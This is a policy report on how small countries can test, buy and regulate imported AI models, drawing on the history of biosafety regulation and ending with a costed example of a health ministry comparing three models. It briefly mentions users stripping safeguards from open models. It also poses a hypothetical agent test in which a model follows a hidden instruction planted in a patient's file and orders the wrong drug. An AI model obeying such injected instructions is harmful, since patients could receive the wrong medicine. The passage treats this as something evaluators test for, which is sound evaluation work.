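The GEF's evaluators found in 2006 that only the countries then joining the European Union had harmonised their biosafety rules. Those countries had to adopt EU law to join. In return they got access to a large market and a common agency with its own scientists and budget, and no other region could offer its members anything similar.

Governments elsewhere also disagreed about the technology. In 2002, neighbouring countries in southern Africa made three different decisions about the same American maize. Countries that share a scientific assessment can still decide differently, as Canada and Australia are free to do. But a government that does not want the crop at all has little reason to help pay for assessing it.

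The small number of applications was probably just as important. Suppose two regulators each spend one person-year setting up a shared process, and each shared assessment then saves three months of one person's work. They need eight applications to save as much time as they spent. That takes four years if they receive two applications a year, but 40 years if they receive one every five years.

Cooperation has other drawbacks. The OECD warns that a common regional procedure may move only as fast as the slowest agency, and that commitment can fade when key staff leave. It describes one effort by Bangladesh, Bhutan, India and Sri Lanka that began with informal talks at a conference in 2014. The four countries had already agreed to the same international guidelines on food safety and traded food with one another, so they started with more in common than many regions have. Even so, the aim was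 to harmonise how they assess food, which falls short of accepting one another's assessments.

A shared AI team would have work from its first day, because neighbouring ministries often use the same few models, but the political obstacles would remain.

### Which findings about AI models transfer

The argument over reusing foreign crop trials was about whether the trial site and the country reusing the results were alike in relevant ways. The same reasoning applies to AI assessments, but the answer depends on the finding.

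| Finding from abroad | Does it transfer? | What the importing country still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The model can carry out a particular cyberattack | Yes | How many of its own systems are open to that attack |
| The developer protects the weights well | Yes, until the developer's practices change | Whether the audit is recent |
| Users can strip the safeguards from an open model | Yes | How it would respond to misuse |
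| The model refuses to help make a pathogen | Only for the languages tested | Whether it also refuses in local languages |
| The model gives safe medical advice in Swahili | Partly, between countries that speak Swahili | Whether it knows local medicines, brand names and slang |
| Clinic staff catch the model's mistakes | No | How many mistakes its own staff catch |

A country can more safely rely on foreign evidence that a model can do something dangerous than on evidence that it can't. If British testers get a model to break into a network, the model has that ability wherever it is used. If they fail, someone with better tools or more computing time may still succeed.

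Even a finding that applies fully in another country may leave an important local question open. Suppose a foreign institute reports that a model can break into 60% of servers that have a certain old flaw. One country surveys 1,000 public servers and finds the flaw in 50 of them. Another surveys the same number and finds it in 400. An attacker who used the model against all the servers with the flaw could expect to break into 30 in the first country and 240 in the second. Neither country needs to repeat the hacking test, which takes rare specialists, but both need to count the servers that have the flaw. Their own technicians can do this, and the count would itself be a meaningful assessment.

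Canada and Australia insist on identical applications, and an AI evaluator has to be just as strict about whether a foreign institute tested the same product. The institute may have tested an earlier version, one with different filters, or one that could use tools the local product lacks. A country can place little reliance on the institute's report unless the report gives the model, version, settings and date. The institutes' joint tests of anonymous models do not meet this condition.

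### An African AI safety institute

Regional bodies could handle the findings that transfer only between neighbouring countries. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) proposes an African AI safety institute, an annual African Union forum, and an early warning system with test sets for more than 25 African languages. It also cites a call for a smaller regional task force under the African AI Council.

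Some countries need to rely on assessments made elsewhere. Segun and colleagues report that only 11 of 41 African countries in a global index showed any activity on the safety, accuracy and reliability of AI, and even weak evidence counted. Kenya was the only country with evidence in all three of the index's categories, and part of that evidence was a government plan calling for a future national AI strategy. The index counted policies and projects, so even a good score would not show that a country had tested a model.

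Segun and colleagues also note that Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, which makes complex automated tests of frontier models difficult. The institute therefore has good reason to leave such tests to others at first. The lack of computing power matters less for language tests. At the earlier estimate of 100 hours of checking per 1,000 answers, one round of tests in 25 languages would take 2,500 hours per model. Testing ten models twice a year would take about 25 person-years annually, which is far beyond Kenya's team of four but manageable for a continental institute.

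Funding the institute would be harder. A budget of $10 million a year, roughly what a typical national institute had in 2024, would come to about $180,000 for each of the African Union's 55 members if split equally. Most governments could afford this, but African governments' biosafety budgets suggest many would pay late or not at all. Foreign donors could fill the gap, as they have for much of the African Union's other work. One of the proposal's co-authors works for IDRC, the Canadian development agency.

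The institute's funders will influence what it tests. Institutes in rich countries concentrate heavily on cyberattacks and biological weapons. Segun and colleagues want more attention to harms such as election deepfakes and the loss of call-centre jobs. They also worry that commercially attractive African languages will get most of the attention. An institute funded mainly by its largest members could easily repeat that pattern, for example by testing models every month in Hausa but never in Tigrinya.

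African governments could threaten the institute's independence as much as foreign donors could. Segun and colleagues describe activists' fears about facial recognition cameras in Uganda and Zimbabwe. An institute that answers to governments would struggle to publish a critical report on a system that one of their police forces uses. Its founders would need to decide who can block a report before choosing a location for the headquarters.

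ZAZIBONA's history suggests starting with a few willing countries. Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda could share Swahili tests, and Nigeria and Niger could do the same for Hausa. They could begin without a treaty by scoring one another's results, as the OECD recommends for food regulators. A continental institute could grow out of these groups later. But countries whose languages are not widely spoken elsewhere might find no partners, and they probably need help most.

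In theory, a global body would solve more of the problem, because an importing country could rely on assessments by a body it belonged to. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would develop out of the existing network of institutes. But the proposal includes a possible agreement to deny advanced chips to countries without an approved system for regulating frontier AI, which would give chip-making countries considerable power over the rest. Belfield also expects such institutions to take years or decades to develop, which is too late for a ministry choosing a chatbot next year.

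### Should small countries leave frontier testing to others?

There is a strong case for relying on other countries' frontier tests, because the tests require specialists, secrecy and years of work, and every extra tester adds to the risk of a leak. A small country that spent its budget on repeating British cyber tests would probably do them worse, and nobody would have tested the model in the country's own languages.

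But the institutes that do this work belong to governments with their own interests. The United States wants to sell American models and keep ahead of China. Britain hosts Google DeepMind and is seeking resources from OpenAI and Anthropic for its new biosecurity laboratory. An institute can serve its government's interests without publishing anything false, by testing a rival's models more often or by withholding findings about an ability that its own intelligence services would like to use. Withheld findings are the bigger danger for a country that relies on others' assessments, because it can't check what was never published.

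Readers can correct for some of this. A finding that goes against the institute's national interest, such as CAISI's finding on the low cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro, deserves more trust. Agreement between institutes in rival countries is stronger evidence than agreement between institutes in allied ones, if the rival institutes ran separate tests.

A country can also check a small part of an assessment made elsewhere. Suppose a foreign institute reports that a model refused 90% of harmful requests and is willing to share its questions. In an afternoon, one local tester could pick 30 at random, put them to the same version of the model and count the refusals. If the reported figure is right, the model should refuse about 27, and it would refuse 21 or fewer only about once in 500 such checks. A result that low would be a good reason to ask questions before relying on the rest of the report, though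 it would not prove dishonesty, because the settings might differ.

Spot checks do not work for the most dangerous abilities, because an institute should not share the test questions and a small country should not want to store them. For these abilities, a country has little choice but to rely on others' assessments, and it should plan for what it will do if they stop publishing. In September 2026, Britain's own access to new American models was in doubt for several weeks. Any country relying on the British results would have had to wait too, and no one in Washington or London would have had to consult it.

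## How could a national AI evaluation programme avoid the same weaknesses?

A government has the most power over an AI company just before signing a contract. It can refuse to buy until it has tested the product, and it can pay for the tests from the purchase budget, without needing a donor or a new law. A health ministry could compare three models in two languages for roughly $34,000, most of it wages. Governments have far less power over products they do not buy. The European Union can demand access to a foreign developer's model, but few other importers have a market that companies are as unwilling to lose.

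### Paying for the tests

Many biosafety offices relied on donors for training, equipment and even help with their reports. The simplest way to avoid depending on donors is to include the cost of evaluation in the product's budget, as *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) recommends. Galdon Clavell and Magaard work for Eticas, a group that sells AI audits and would gain from such a rule. If a finance ministry reserved 5% of every AI contract for independent testing, a $1 million contract would provide $50,000. The rule works badly for small contracts, because a district hospital that spends $20,000 on a chatbot would have only $1,000 for testing. It would need to use results from the ministry or a neighbouring country.

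Permanent staff need a regular budget line. Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028, with less than 0.5% for oversight and governance, according to Galdon Clavell and Magaard. A 0.5% share would still be $21 million, enough for about 600 tests at $34,000 each.

A government could also charge suppliers a fee. Companies would pass it on to the public through higher prices, but the money would arrive every year. However, an evaluator that depends on fees has a reason to keep companies happy. The finance ministry could reduce this risk by collecting the fee itself and charging the same amount whatever the test finds.

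Grants are still useful for things that last, such as a set of medical questions in a minority language. Adan and colleagues recommend that evaluators get written, multi-year terms for access to models and the right to publish and reuse their work. The same terms would make sense for grants.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard expect more from donors. They estimate that about a dozen institutions provide most of the $350 million to $600 million spent each year on AI for development, and they know of none that makes independent evaluation a binding condition. Adding that condition to every grant would probably produce tests sooner than waiting for parliaments to act. But whoever commissions an audit can also withhold it. In 2020, Eticas finished auditing a child-welfare system in a Latin American country at the prompting of the international institution that had funded it. The institutions that commissioned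 the audit never released it.

The donor is sometimes also the developer. In May 2026, Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership that includes credits for Anthropic's models in health and education programmes in poorer countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard warn that these programmes will depend on one commercial model and its vendor's benchmarks. A ministry that accepts a free product should therefore set aside money to test it.

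Computing costs less than many proposals imply. In *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a February 2026 brief for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Dias estimates that testing a medium or large model on one's own machines takes at least four to eight graphics processors (GPUs). Renting GPUs from Google costs between $500 and $64,000 a month, depending on their power. An evaluator who needs them for two weeks a year has little reason to buy any, provided that the evaluator pays the rental bill and nobody else can cancel the account.

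Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, propose that every region have a shared computing centre with at least 10,000 high-end GPUs. That might help countries build and run their own models, but it is over a thousand times what Dias estimates is needed to test one. They also want three to five certified technical regulators in each of the least developed countries within three years, a target more relevant to testing. A team of that size could test several purchases a year and so get the practice that biosafety officials lacked.

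### Replacing borrowed tests

BBQ, a set of English questions about social bias, covers race, religion, gender and several other traits, but not caste. Indian evaluators who wanted to include caste had to do much more than translate the questions, and such work can take months. Dias describes how they went through the question templates by hand, had people judge whether each one made sense in India, translated them into seven languages, had translators check the results, and created new scoring measures.

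Local people can also write the questions from the start. Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian group, brought together Hindi-speaking social workers, journalists and people from affected communities to write or adapt over 1,000 prompts about hate speech and sex-related crimes. The project sensibly used an international framework as a template and recorded where it did not fit India.

The evaluator should keep most of its test questions unpublished, although outsiders can't criticise questions they can't see. A ministry could publish the questions it retires each year and let a university inspect the rest.

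Real user requests make the best test questions, but privacy law may make them hard to collect. Dias reports that AICE Africa, a Kenyan research organisation, had to use expensive techniques to comply with data protection rules, although removing personal details could have protected people equally well at a fraction of the cost. An evaluator should agree on a method with the data protection authority before collecting any data.

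The evaluator should also compare its AI judge with human judges in each language, and stop using it in any language where they disagree too often. It should set the maximum acceptable rate of disagreement in advance, because a team that is short of time will be tempted to accept a bad judge.

Someone also has to read the finished reports to avoid repeating the Biosafety Clearing-House's mistake. A reviewer could pick ten a year at random, check whether each contains a fact that the developer did not supply and whether any result could have changed the decision, and then try to reproduce one finding. At two days per report, this would take one person about a month. In a small country the reviewer probably knows the evaluators, so it would be better to exchange reports with a neighbouring country.

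### Checking the developer's evidence

A ministry cannot repeat every test in a system card, but it can pick the two or three claims that matter most to its decision and ask the developer for the settings needed to rerun the tests behind them. If the developer refuses, the ministry can treat those claims as unproven and rely on its own test questions.

An evaluation programme needs permission to publish before it runs a test, because anyone who dislikes the result is unlikely to grant it afterwards. Galdon Clavell and Magaard support this with evidence from large publicly funded heart trials in the United States. Before researchers had to register their plans in advance, 57% of these trials reported a benefit, compared with 8% afterwards, though other changes in medicine may explain some of the fall. A ministry can register its own plans cheaply by publishing its question topics, pass mark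 and method before it sees any answers.

A buyer should keep its own records once a product is in use. Dias notes that an American privacy law stops companies from giving users' communications to foreign authorities, even in anonymised form, unless the two countries have a suitable agreement. A ministry that expects usage data from a developer in California may therefore never receive it.

Monitoring can take little staff time. Suppose a pharmacist reads 100 randomly chosen answers a month, which takes about eight hours, and the tool made dangerous errors 2% of the time when the ministry bought it. If nothing has changed, the pharmacist will find six or more errors in a month only about once every five years. If an update has raised the rate to 6%, that will happen in just over half of all months, so the ministry will probably notice within two months. A sample this small will usually miss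 rare failures, so the ministry also needs an easy way for nurses to report mistakes.

### What a small buyer can demand

Procurement has a diplomatic advantage over regulation. The EU's AI rules apply to companies based abroad, and Dias reports that they drew threats of tariffs. Most developing countries could not withstand such pressure, especially if they depend on aid. A ministry that gives every bidder the same test is much harder to accuse of protectionism.

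Cai and Guan want contracts to prevent lock-in, where leaving a supplier is too expensive for the buyer. Their proposed terms include data the buyer can take elsewhere, open interfaces, model documentation, training for local staff and a planned exit. These would apply to projects with both Chinese and Western companies. They also want contracts to set conditions for access to source code or weights, but a small buyer is unlikely to get such terms from the developer of a closed model.

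| Demand | Could a small country get it alone? |
|---|---|
| Test the product before signing, and publish the results | Yes, if it can choose another supplier |
| Keep its own records and take its data when it leaves | Yes |
| Receive reports of serious incidents elsewhere | Probably |
| Get 60 days' notice before the model changes | Often, though the vendor may need the developer's agreement |
| Recover compensation it pays to injured patients | Perhaps, up to a limit |
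| See training records or a version without safeguards | Very unlikely |

Many ministries buy from a local vendor that rents the model from a foreign developer. The vendor cannot promise access it does not have, so the ministry should ask to see the vendor's contract with the developer before signing. Several countries buying together could ask for more, and Cai and Guan recommend regional purchasing of cloud services and models. But joint buyers have to agree on a product and a timetable, and a country whose main language the others don't speak may be outvoted.

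The main limit of procurement is that it covers only what the government buys. A hospital contract does not protect citizens who ask a free chatbot about their medicines. To protect them, a country needs a law, although its existing rules on privacy, medical products and consumer protection may already cover some of these uses.

### The EU, South Korea and Vietnam

Three recent laws apply to foreign AI developers, but they give governments very different powers.

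| | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act | Vietnam's AI law |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | Since 22 January 2026 | Detailed rules since 1 May 2026, high-risk list since 15 August 2026 |
| Delayed | Most rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 or August 2028 | Most investigations and fines, for at least a year | Some duties under the high-risk list, during a grace period |
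| What officials can obtain | Information and access to the model, including source code | Reports on how the company manages risk | Technical files, logs and training data during an inspection |
| Main sanction | Fine of up to 3% of global turnover, or withdrawal of the model | Fine of up to 30 million won for ignoring an order on high-impact AI | Suspension or recall, and administrative penalties |

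The EU has by far the strongest right to test. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says the AI Office may evaluate a model when the developer's information is not enough, and may appoint independent experts to do so. The powers apply wherever the company is headquartered, and a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with companies as the AI Office's first choice, with formal powers in reserve.

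The EU's delay affects the uses that would matter most to a health ministry. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that rules for high-risk systems now start in December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products in August 2028. So European officials can already examine a general-purpose model, but many of the rules for a hospital product that contains it have not yet taken effect.

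South Korea's law also covers foreign systems that affect Korean users, as Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations may have to plan for risks and report the results to the science ministry. A foreign company needs a representative in the country if, for example, it averages a million daily users there, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters. If a country of two million people copied this threshold, almost no foreign companies would meet it.

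Korea's fines are small. Chambers and Partners' *Doing Business In* (2026) puts the maximum for breaking the rules on high-impact AI, such as systems used in medicine, at 30 million won (about $20,000), and only after the company has ignored an order to correct the problem. In the EU, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of $300 million. Korea's law usefully gives officials a local contact and written records, but the threat of a fine will not persuade a large developer to open its models.

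Vietnam's law is the most relevant to a typical importer because it focuses on how people use AI. The government lists 46 high-risk systems in areas including healthcare, education, banking, transport and the courts (Vietnam Briefing, *46 High-Risk AI Systems to Face Enhanced Regulatory Oversight in Vietnam*). The list took effect in August with a grace period (Digital Policy Alert, *Decision promulgating List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems*). Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) describes the May decree as the first detailed guidance on applying the law.

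Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires companies to classify the risk of the AI systems they sell. High-risk systems then need a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the law's requirements, before anyone uses them. A registered outside body must assess some of these systems, while the company may assess the rest itself or hire someone to do it. Foreign sellers of any high-risk system need a legal contact in Vietnam, and those whose system needs outside certification must have an office or representative there.

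This repeats some of the mistakes made in biosafety, because the company writes the first account of its own product and a hospital may adopt the company's classification. But officials can inspect high-risk systems periodically, run sample tests on medium-risk ones, and suspend a system if the company was dishonest. Companies do not have to reveal source code, detailed algorithms or model parameters when they explain their systems, but this matters little for a test of medical advice in Vietnamese.

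A clause on damages gives Vietnamese hospitals a strong reason to negotiate. If a high-risk system harms a patient even though the hospital used it correctly, the hospital must normally pay compensation. It can ask the seller or developer to reimburse it if they have agreed to this. A hospital that signs the vendor's standard contract without reading it could therefore pay for the vendor's mistake.

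A law also has to change what companies do. New York City has required annual bias audits of hiring software, but fewer than 5% of the employers covered by the law published one, according to Galdon Clavell and Magaard. A small country would do better to require tests of a few products and enforce the rule than to require hundreds of reports it can't review.

### Public systems or frontier models?

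Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that evaluators have their priorities wrong. AI safety institutes concentrate on the future risks of the most capable models, yet Eticas found fewer than 20 independent audits or assessments, published over ten years, of AI systems in use across Latin America, the Caribbean, Africa, South Asia and Southeast Asia. By comparison, researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone.

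The unreleased child-welfare audit contains the kind of information they think governments lack. The system scored 3.9 million children each month and sent an alert for the 5% with the highest scores. Its developers reported 0.94 out of 1 on a measure of how accurately it ranked the children overall. But its alerts missed 27% of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families.

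About three in every 1,000 children were separated, or roughly 11,700 in all. The system would have flagged about 195,000 children to find about 8,500 of them, so only one alert in 23 would have been for a child who was later separated. Separation was also a poor measure of danger, because many children suffer serious abuse without entering a separation programme. The developers had chosen it because the system could predict it well. The system scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although its training data included none.

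An audit of Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate, was more useful because the Inter-American Development Bank published it. The system was trained to predict deaths in hospital. Among the patients aged 18 to 39 whom it flagged, 68% of the men but only 39% of the women died there. Eticas, the auditor, found this in 2,874 hospital records without needing the system's weights. But the developer supplied the records, so the audit still depended partly on the company's choice of data.

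These cases support the claim that audits of systems in use find serious problems at modest cost. They are weaker evidence about imported frontier models, because both systems were narrow prediction tools and one was Brazilian. The comparison also omits harms, such as cyberattacks, from models that people use abroad.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard are nevertheless right that a small country's own evaluators should spend their time on domestic systems. Others can test models' hacking ability on its behalf, but nobody abroad will check whether its child-welfare system works. Even if frontier models pose the greater danger, a team of four can do much more about problems in domestic systems.

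Dias also puts public services such as health and education first, as do Cai and Guan, but they would start differently. Dias recommends a national assessment of AI risks and a list of the qualities to test for. When resources are short, Dias would also give early priority to checking organisations' procedures, which is easier than testing products. Cai and Guan propose three phases, starting with training, data protection and open procurement, and leaving model evaluation until the third.

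Some countries never got past drafting a biosafety framework, and both plans could stall in the same way. A country that spends three years on risk maps and training may reach the third phase with no money and no experience. Cai and Guan want basic skills in evaluation and procurement from the start, and the quickest way to acquire them is to test one real purchase in the first year. The team can draw up its national list of risks after it has seen how a product fails.

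### A health ministry compares three models

A health ministry wants an assistant that answers nurses' questions about medicines in Amharic and Tigrinya. Three companies offer one. The ministry writes 2,000 questions in each language and asks each model every question five times, which produces 60,000 answers. At 1,000 tokens per answer and an illustrative $10 per million tokens, the answers cost $600. Checking 5% of them by hand, at five minutes each, takes 250 hours.

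Those two figures leave out most of the work. The table adds the rest, assuming wages of $15 an hour for nurses and pharmacists and $25 for an engineer. A ministry should substitute its own.

| Item | Amount of work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Write 4,000 questions and agree on the answers | 667 hours | $10,000 |
| Generate 60,000 answers | 60 million tokens | $600 |
| Run an AI judge on all of them | About 60 million tokens | $600 |
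| Check 3,000 answers by hand | 250 hours | $3,750 |
| Have a second person check a fifth of those | 50 hours | $750 |
| Engineer for three months | 480 hours | $12,000 |
| Run 1,800 agent tests | 180 million tokens | $1,800 |
| Check the agent tests by hand | 300 hours | $4,500 |
| **Total** | | **$34,000** |

The agent tests are necessary only if the assistant can take actions such as ordering medicines or changing a patient's record. The budget covers 100 tasks in each language, with three attempts by each of the three models. For each attempt, it allows 100,000 tokens and ten minutes to review what the model did.

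Tokens make up only 9% of the total cost, so their price has little effect on the budget. At DeepSeek V4 Pro's May 2026 output price, all the tokens would cost about $1,040 instead of $3,000. If the models wrote 5,000 tokens per answer, including their reasoning, the answers would cost $3,000 instead of $600 at the illustrative price. The agent tests could increase the budget more, since at a million tokens per attempt their tokens alone would cost $18,000.

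Dias cites a much larger bill, from Stanford's HELM project, to illustrate how expensive evaluation can be. HELM spent $38,001 on access to closed models and used about 19,500 hours of GPU time on open ones. But it compared 30 models on seven qualities and sent them over 17 million queries, nearly 300 times as many as this ministry needs.

Asking each question five times shows whether a model gives the same nurse different advice on different days. The people checking by hand should still read answers to 500 different questions for each model in each language, rather than five answers to the same 100. The ministry can also compare their scores with the AI judge's to decide how far to trust it. If the scores match in Amharic but not in Tigrinya, the ministry can use the judge to search the remaining Amharic answers for rare errors and ignore it in Tigrinya.

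Before seeing any results, the ministry sets its rule. An earlier survey found that nurses who use the printed guide make dangerous mistakes about 4% of the time. The ministry will reject any model that is probably worse than that in either language, and will buy the cheapest of the others. These are invented results from the hand checks:

| Model | Price per year | Dangerous errors in 500 Amharic answers | Dangerous errors in 500 Tigrinya answers |
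|---|---|---|---|
| A | $400,000 | 4 | 36 |
| B | $500,000 | 6 | 9 |
| C | $650,000 | 5 | 7 |

A ministry that tested only in Amharic would buy model A, which is the cheapest and made the fewest errors. This ministry also tested in Tigrinya, where model A's true error rate is probably between 5% and 10%, so it rejects A. Models B and C are both probably below 4%, and the two-error difference between them could easily be chance, so the ministry buys B rather than pay another $150,000 a year for C.

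If nurses ask 100,000 questions a year in Tigrinya, model A would give about 7,200 dangerous answers and model B about 1,800. Choosing B costs an extra $100,000 a year, or about $19 for each dangerous answer avoided. If B followed a hidden instruction in a patient's file and ordered the wrong drug during an agent test, the ministry could still buy B with the ordering function switched off.

Retesting costs less than the first comparison because only model B needs it. Each retest, with 800 fresh questions and two weeks of an engineer's time, would cost about $8,000. The first comparison, five retests over a three-year contract and a monthly sample of 100 answers would cost $78,500 in total, about 5% of the $1.5 million contract. If model A's developer later announces that it has fixed the model's problems with Tigrinya, the ministry can check for another $8,000, and it can switch to A if its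 contract with B's vendor allows.
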